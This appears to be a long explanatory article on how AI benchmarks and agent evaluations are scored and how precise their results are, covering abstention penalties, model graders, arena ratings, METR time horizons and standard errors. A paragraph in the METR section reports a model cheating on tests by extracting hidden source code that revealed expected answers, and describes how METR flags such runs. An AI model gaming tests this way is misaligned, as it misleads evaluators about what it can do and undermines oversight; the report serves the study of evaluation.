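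Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the prompt. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the confidence that the tester wants a model to have before it answers. The expected score of answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. If $t$ is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2). The expected score for answering is then 0.2 points if $p$ is 0.8 and −0.2 if $p$ is 0.7. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1 and 9. The tester has to decide how many right answers one wrong answer cancels, just as they have to choose the value of $k$ for a missed melanoma.

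The idea is old, and some national exams already deduct points for wrong answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the rule of answering only when confidence exceeds a cost-based threshold to work by Chow in 1970. Kalai and colleagues mainly add the proposal to state the rule in each question of the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Artificial Analysis now runs a version of the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline.

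Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to test a simple way to reduce hallucinations. A model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With GPT-5 and no stated rule, this lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the same method raised the average score from 0.18 to 0.30. Under that rule, the method also improved the scores of the three other leading models of late 2025 that were tested.

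A stated penalty gives a model a reason to abstain but no information about how likely its answer is to be right, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes of an equivalent rule. Without the double-checking, all four models in the SimpleQA experiment scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Moon tested twelve versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. The wording had changed the models' behaviour, but the stakes had not. In a separate test, Moon gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct,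 and the threshold still had almost no effect, so the models' poor estimates of their own accuracy cannot fully explain the result. The larger models in the SimpleQA experiment did abstain more as the penalty rose. A tester who states a penalty should therefore vary it and see whether the model's behaviour changes, because a high abstention rate alone does not show that a model is following the rule.

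### Guessing rates in autumn 2026

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, routinely scores abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set as 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains. The current version has dropped questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports accuracy and two other measures. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It is really a guessing rate, because it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted that it did not know.

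Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late-October results for Google and Anthropic models, and Artificial Analysis added OpenAI's newest models on 17 November. The figures marked "about" in this table are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 |
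| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 48 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | not given | 55% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not given | 59% | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 67 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate of 59% means that it gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that 59% of its answers were wrong. The rate favours models that rarely answer. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%, and the third-lowest rate on the benchmark, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Models' knowledge has improved quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

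Which of Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon does better on this benchmark depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, and Carbon between 4% and 5%. With a penalty of 1 point, Fable 5.2 leads by 67 to 54. With a penalty of 3, the two would be almost level, at about 43 and 44. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would fall to about −29 while Carbon stayed above zero, although either model might abstain more if the prompt stated the higher penalty. Fable 5.2 would be more useful to someone who checks every answer before using it, but Carbon looks like the safer choice for a service that passes answers straight to customers, where one false statement can undo the value of many true ones.

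## Measures for open-ended work, agents and whole sets of tests

Accuracy, sensitivity and the Brier score all require a tester to know the right answer. Summaries of long reports and conversations with angry customers have no single right answer, so somebody has to judge how good they are.

### Rubrics and model graders

A rubric divides quality into criteria and assigns points to each, which makes different graders' judgements more alike. Having experts apply a rubric to thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so testers often use a language model instead, known as a model grader or LLM judge.

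Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used a model grader to check the conduct of customer-service agents. In a benchmark called τ-bench, the agents talked to simulated airline customers, issued refunds and changed bookings. The grader read whole transcripts and looked for breaches of four rules. An agent had to verify the customer's identity, charge and refund the correct amounts, make no unauthorised changes, and not let the customer talk it out of company policy. A minor breach counted 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1, and the worst breach in a conversation set its severity. The safety score is

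$$1 - P(\text{breach}) \times \text{average severity of the conversations with a breach}$$

An agent that committed a medium breach in 10% of conversations and one that committed a serious breach in 5% would both score 0.95, though an airline might much prefer the first. Rabanser's team reported safety separately from its overall reliability score, partly because averages hide rare disasters.

Testers check a model grader by having people grade a sample of the same answers. The share of identical verdicts is the simplest measure of agreement, but it has the same weakness as accuracy. If people pass 90 answers in 100, a grader that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time without noticing a single bad answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

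$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes an answer. The grader that passes everything has a kappa of 0. Another grader fails ten answers, six of them correctly. It agrees with people 92% of the time, only slightly more often than the first grader, but its kappa is 0.56.

People also disagree with each other, so a tester should compare how often the model agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), where GPT-4 and human experts chose the better of two answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the experts.

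The same work described three biases that testers still look for. Graders may prefer whichever answer comes first, and GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only about two-thirds of cases when the researchers swapped the order. Graders may also prefer longer answers. When the researchers padded answers with reworded repeats of points already made, two older models preferred the padded version about nine times in ten, and GPT-4 did so about one time in eleven. Graders also seemed to favour their own writing, but there was too little data to be sure.

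These biases matter more than random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over a thousand answers, while a bias toward long answers consistently favors a wordy model. A tester can reduce them by running every comparison in both orders and using a grader from a different company. Neither remedy helps if the grader lacks the knowledge to spot an error.

People still grade some of the hardest work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design evaluations for its own research and had its staff score the designs. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the staff found none good enough to use, although they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it.

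### Arena ratings

Arenas ask people only which of two answers they prefer. To turn the votes into ratings, organisers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the Elo formula in chess. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If A leads by 100 points, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10<sup>−0.25</sup>), so A should win about 64% of comparisons. A 200-point lead corresponds to 76%, and a 400-point lead to 91%. On this scale, GPT-6.2 Astra's 47-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-3D would mean winning 57% of comparisons, an advantage that a user who tried each model once or twice would hardly notice.

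The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave them unchanged, so a rating of 1318 does not show that a model is good enough for any purpose. It also does not show whether the preferred answers were true or how strongly people preferred them.

Giving each model a single rating also assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs of models. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. Real votes need not follow this pattern, because programmers may prefer A's code while people who want help with a letter prefer C. The ratings then depend on who votes and what they ask, even without manipulation. Chatbot Arena's organisers have tried to separate style from substance by adding answer length and formatting to the formula, which changed the order of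 some leading models.

### Success over repeated tries

An agent may complete a task today and fail at it tomorrow. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chances over $k$ tries are

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = p^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. If tries are independent, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a pass@5 of 99.8% but a pass^5 of only 16.8%. A company could truthfully advertise the higher figure for an agent that most customers would find unreliable.

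Pass@k is the right measure when it is easy to tell which attempt is good. A mathematician with a proof-checking program can discard four failed proofs and keep the fifth. An airline whose agent issues refunds can't discard the wrong ones afterwards, so it needs pass^k, which measures whether every attempt succeeds.

The two formulas assume that an agent has the same chance of success on every task, which is rarely true. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore solved about 67% of the tasks at least once and 33% every time. If it had had an independent 50% chance of success on each of six tries at every task, the figures would have been 98% and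 2%. Both patterns can produce the same average success rate, so testers have to run each task several times to find out how an agent's failures are distributed.

### What Rabanser and colleagues found about agents

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with each of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

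One measure of an agent's consistency takes the success rate $\hat{p}$ on each task and averages $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ over all tasks. With five runs per task, five successes or five failures give a score of 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, so readers also need to see its accuracy.

The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and asked the agents how confident they were. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. Surprisingly, most coped well with broken tools, but many were sensitive to harmless rewording. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways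 to approach a task. Calibration improved clearly, and the newest models broke the airline's rules less often. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach.

This is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds. It is weaker evidence about agents in late 2026, because the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The team also used only one harness per benchmark, and a better harness might have caught some of the failures.

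### METR's time horizon

Success rates of 60% on one agent benchmark and 30% on another give little idea of what an agent can do. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with others at METR, proposed measuring ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model on each task, usually six times, and fits a logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the curve can be written as

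$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. For 80% success, $(t/h)^\beta$ must equal ¼, which gives a horizon of $h/4^{1/\beta}$. Suppose that $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 1. The model then succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be under two and a half minutes, so measuring it would take many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the estimate. METR gives similar reasons for not reporting that figure.

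Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends the 80% horizon for deciding how much work to give an agent without review, though one failure in five is still too many for most unreviewed work. Neither horizon is the time an agent spends working, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&amp;D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates in November, using new tasks that take people much longer. According to Faisal, it found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase each year.

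The chart of these horizons has become very influential. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Critics, including some at METR, have several objections.

**The human times are uncertain.** According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January version had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Faisal reports that the human times in the November tasks are mostly estimates too. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that accounting for people's failed attempts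 would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

**The choice of tasks affects the trend.** When METR moved to the January version, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, although the models had not changed. The growth rate is therefore more dependable than any single horizon, but still inexact.

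**Long tasks are scarce.** *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using, so it needed harder ones.

**The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different increases in difficulty.** METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 models. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.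 Some of the growth between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and the models of early 2025 was therefore probably less impressive than it looked. The objection does not apply to more recent growth, because above 30 minutes Fithian's curve is close to METR's straight line.

Models sometimes cheat on tests. METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which people then review, but undetected cheating still counts as success.

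**Most jobs are messier than METR's tasks.** METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and to have a clear test of success. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire who doesn't know the project. Agents did worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those from the companies' data. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which relied on models' scores on a different index, but the error would have to be enormous to explain all of it. A horizon of a working week is best read as a result about well-specified technical tasks.

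### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Naam's extrapolation uses scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, so a simple average would favour models tested on easier ones. Exam boards have the same problem when pupils sit different papers, and they solve it with item-response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils together.

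Epoch treats each benchmark as one large item. Ho, Denain and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The formula is close to the arena formula, but it compares models with benchmarks instead of with each other. METR's curve also has the same form, but it measures difficulty by how long the tasks take humans.

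If an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 160, and $\alpha$ is 0.1 for both, a model with an ability of 150 should score 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. A model with an ability of 160 should score 95% and 50%. The extra ten points of ability add 7 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 23 on the hard one. Two models that took different tests can still get scores on the same scale, provided that other models took both tests. The index can also track progress over years in which individual benchmarks appear and become too easy.

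The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as they are in an arena, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of 80. The formula also gives each model just one ability. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks the index down by field:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
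| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

The overall order would mislead a company that wants help with programming. Newer models now lead the index, but a high position does not show that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

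### Why combining rankings forces trade-offs

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a set of tests to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with at least three candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet a few modest conditions at once. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, must not let a single voter decide everything, and must not let the order of candidates A and B depend on how voters rank C.

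Average rank, a common way to combine tests, breaks the last condition. Suppose that A beats B on three tests and B beats A on two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Then somebody adds a weaker model, C:

| Model | Rank on three tests | Rank on two tests | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and C is in last place.

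Averaging the scores themselves avoids this problem, but gives more influence to tests on which scores are widely spread. If A scores 92 and 40 on two tests and B scores 85 and 50, B has the higher average, 67.5 to 66. If harder marking halves both scores on the second test, A leads by 56 to 55, even though the order on each test has not changed.

Zhang and Hardt examined seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tests in a benchmark differed in how they ranked the models, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking. An organiser can make the ranking stable by choosing tests that rank models similarly, but the extra tests add little information. Very different tests cover more abilities, but the winner depends heavily on how the organiser combines the results. Someone choosing a model for a known purpose can avoid much of this difficulty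 by looking at the relevant tests separately or weighting them for that purpose.

### Apparent jumps

The choice of metric can also affect how fast models seem to improve. Around 2022, researchers reported that some abilities seemed absent in smaller language models and seemed to appear suddenly in larger ones. They called these abilities emergent, and some worried that dangerous ones might appear without warning.

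Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that a problem takes 30 steps and a single mistake spoils the answer. If each step is right with probability $p$, exact match gives an expected score of $p^{30}$:

| Accuracy per step | Success on all 30 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
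| 97% | 40% |
| 99% | 74% |

Accuracy per step rises by nine percentage points, while the benchmark score goes from near failure to a comfortable pass. When Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by counting how much of each answer was wrong, the sudden jumps became steady improvement. They also found that over 92% of the reported jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred with just two metrics, exact match and one that gave credit only when the model ranked the right option first.

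The jump still matters to users. If someone needs all 30 steps to be right, a model that gets 27 right is useless to them, and it becomes useful only when it gets the last three right too. But a developer who also measures accuracy per step has a better chance of predicting that change.

The same arithmetic may help to explain METR's chart. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without a mistake, and at 99.5% this rises to 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can complete. This is only a rough model, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but it shows how a steady fall in errors could make time horizons grow exponentially.

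## How precise a benchmark score is

A benchmark score is precise if it would repeat when the same model is tested again on the same benchmark. A score that is 80% on one run and 74% on the next is imprecise. A model might score 80% every time on questions that can be answered from memory instead of by reasoning, in which case the score is precise but not a valid measure of reasoning. Precision in this sense is unrelated to the metric of the same name, which is the share of flagged cases that are true.

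### The standard error of one score

The standard error is roughly how far a measured score typically lies from the score that a model would get on an unlimited supply of similar items. For $n$ independent items, each marked right or wrong, and a measured accuracy of $\hat{p}$, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

If a model answers 80% of 200 items correctly, its score has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.5 points, which gives a range of 74.5% to 85.5%. If testers repeated the test with many fresh sets of 200 items, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A buyer who requires a score of at least 78% could not be confident that this model meets the requirement.

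The standard error of a benchmark score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts standard statistical methods to language models and recommends printing the standard error beneath every score, which few benchmark papers do.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose that model A scores 80% and model B scores 76% on the same 200 items:

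| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 146 | 14 | 160 |
| **A wrong** | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| **Total** | 152 | 48 | 200 |

If the models had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$, or 4.1 points. The 4-point lead would then have an interval from about −4 to 12. But this ignores the fact that neither model had an easier test. The two got the same result on 180 items, and only the other 20 can show which is better. With $b$ items that only A solved and $c$ that only B solved, the paired standard error is

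$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right)}$$

Here $b$ is 14 and $c$ is 6, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The interval runs from −0.3 to 8.3 and includes zero, so we can't tell from this test which model is better. With 1,000 items in the same proportions, the standard error would be 1.0 and the interval would run from about 2 to 6, so we could tell which model is better.

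A tester can calculate in advance how many items a benchmark needs. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ requires about $7.85\,V/\delta^2$ items, where $V$ is the variance of the difference on a single item. In the example, $V$ is 0.098, so detecting a 4-point difference requires about 480 items. With somewhat different assumptions, Miller gets 969 items for a 3-point difference and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. GPQA Diamond has 198 items and SWE-bench Verified has 500.

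Companies usually publish only total scores, so outsiders cannot count the items on which two models disagree. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, so readers can use the second to estimate the first. In the example, this gives 2.8 points instead of 2.2, which is slightly too cautious. By this estimate, two models near 80% on GPQA Diamond need to be about 5.6 points apart before a reader should take their order seriously.

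On a leaderboard with many models, some pairs will differ by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 multiple-choice questions. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly by the usual 5% standard, but only three did after a correction for the number of comparisons. In a simulation with four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time.

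### Related items

The formulas above assume that each item provides separate information. Reading tests often ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. The remedy is a clustered standard error, which works with the total for each group instead of with single items:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g} D_g^2}$$

Here $D_g$ is the model's total score on the items in group $g$, minus the total it would get on them at its average accuracy. If the model tends to get items in the same group right or wrong together, these differences are large, and so is the standard error.

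Miller calculated the standard error for Anthropic's models with and without a correction for related questions. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. On MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, the error nearly doubled. On RACE-H it rose by only a tenth, so a tester has to calculate the correction rather than guess it from the number of groups.

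### Repeated runs

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. If it answers every question $K$ times and the tester averages the results, the squared standard error is

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\overline{\sigma^2}}{K}\right)$$

where $\text{Var}(x)$ is how much the model's long-run success rate $x$ varies between questions, and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average randomness of its answers to a single question. More runs reduce only the second part. Reducing the first takes more questions.

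Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this randomness in agents. They ran three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of several set-ups, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a set-up, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One version of Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4%, so a developer who compared one run before and one run after a change that had no effect could have reported a five-point improvement.

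That version's scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. The total standard error of a single run, from the first formula in this section, is 1.9 points. Since the square of the total is the sum of the squares of its parts, the choice of tasks must account for about 1.3 points. Averaging ten runs would reduce the total to about 1.4 points, and more runs would barely reduce it further.

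Repetition is more valuable when comparing two models, because pairing removes much of the error that comes from the choice of questions. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|
| One answer per problem, unpaired | 11 points |
| Averaged answers, unpaired | 8 points |
| One answer per problem, paired | 8 points |
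| Averaged answers, paired | 2 to 4 points |

Some testers instead lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Miller advises against this. A question the model used to get right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right, and one it got right 40% of the time may become one it always gets wrong. The score then depends more on which questions were chosen, and repeating the test cannot reduce that variation. Bjarnason and colleagues found that agents' scores still varied at a temperature of zero, partly because of how servers process requests. Lowering the temperature also changed what they were measuring. One model's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

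### NIST AI 800-3

A tester who runs a benchmark a thousand times will know very precisely how a model does on those questions, but may still be unsure how it would do on similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those. The two estimates are usually close, but generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty.

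Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose that models A and B from the earlier example each give the same answer every time they are asked the same question. A's benchmark accuracy is then exactly 80% and B's is 76%, so A is certainly better on these 200 items. But another 200 items might include more that only B can solve. For generalized accuracy, the interval for A's lead still runs from −0.3 to 8.3 percentage points, which includes zero.

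Error bars computed only from repeated runs show the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, meaning accuracy on the benchmark's own tasks. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, for relying on such error bars, because most readers want to know about ability beyond those particular tasks. The criticism would not apply if readers cared only about a fixed list, such as the published questions of a driving test.

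Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages), and compared three ways of calculating the uncertainty in the scores. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, explains that the simplest method divides the standard deviation of the results by $\sqrt{n}$. This method makes the intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide. It is valid for generalized accuracy, but running each question several times and averaging the results gives narrower intervals.

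The third method, a generalized linear mixed model, gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. A simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m - d_i, \qquad d_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $p_{mi}$ is the probability that language model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly. As in the Epoch Capabilities Index, this depends on the model's ability, $\theta_m$, and a difficulty, $d_i$, but here each question has its own difficulty. The method is "mixed" because it estimates a separate, fixed ability for each model but treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population. Averaging $p_{mi}$ over that whole population, instead of over the questions in the benchmark, gives generalized accuracy. A fuller version can allow for questions that are unusually hard for one model. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as the bell-shaped distribution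 of difficulties, which a tester should check against the data.

The fitted difficulties also showed that chemistry questions were the hardest part of GPQA Diamond for the 22 models, and that the question writers' own difficulty ratings were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models' results were more consistent across repeated runs of the same question but varied more between questions. Adding questions would therefore improve the score's precision more on the table task, while adding runs would help relatively more on the logic task.

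Neither NIST's method nor Miller's formulas determine which questions count as similar. GPQA Diamond is not a random sample of all science questions, so even a correct interval applies only to questions written and selected in the same way. A pharmaceutical company's chemistry questions may be quite different.

### Prompts, graders and elicitation

A confidence interval also doesn't account for the tester's choices. Epoch AI found that popular testing programs use different instructions and temperature settings even for GPQA Diamond. When it tried several combinations on one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, though GPQA Diamond has so few questions that the difference could have been chance. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports larger effects from rewording inputs without changing their meaning, which lowered scores on widely used benchmarks by up to about 21% and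 accounted for up to half of the variation in performance.

For agents, the harness matters more. Epoch AI found that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

Model graders add an error that more test items cannot remove. Suppose a grader's bias raises a model's score by 2 points. With 200 items and a score near 80%, the 95% interval is wide enough to usually include the true value. With 10,000 items, it extends only 0.8 points either way and will almost always miss the true value. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary 95% intervals for Chatbot Arena data contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. Varying the grader and its instructions, and including that variation in the interval, corrected the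 problem.

Testers often adjust prompts and tools to find out what a model can do at its best, which is called elicitation. If they try ten prompts and report the highest score, some of the gain will be luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises them to tune on one part of the benchmark and report results on another, and suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items for the final score. The network recognises that the number of items matters more than the percentage, because on a small benchmark the reserved items give an imprecise score. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions, which at 80% accuracy gives an uncertainty of 11 points either way.

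### Computing budget

Agents can keep working until they finish or reach a limit, which testers usually set in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised these limits for six models from OpenAI and Anthropic and let them submit new answers after the first. In half of the runs, the models were told whether each answer was correct.

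| Benchmark | Usual limit | New limit | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 points | 11.9 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 points | 15.5 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 1.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |

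The large gains are probably real, but their size is hard to estimate. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, and gains varied widely between models. A task also counted as solved if any submission was correct, even in runs where the model received no feedback on which one was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in those runs, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

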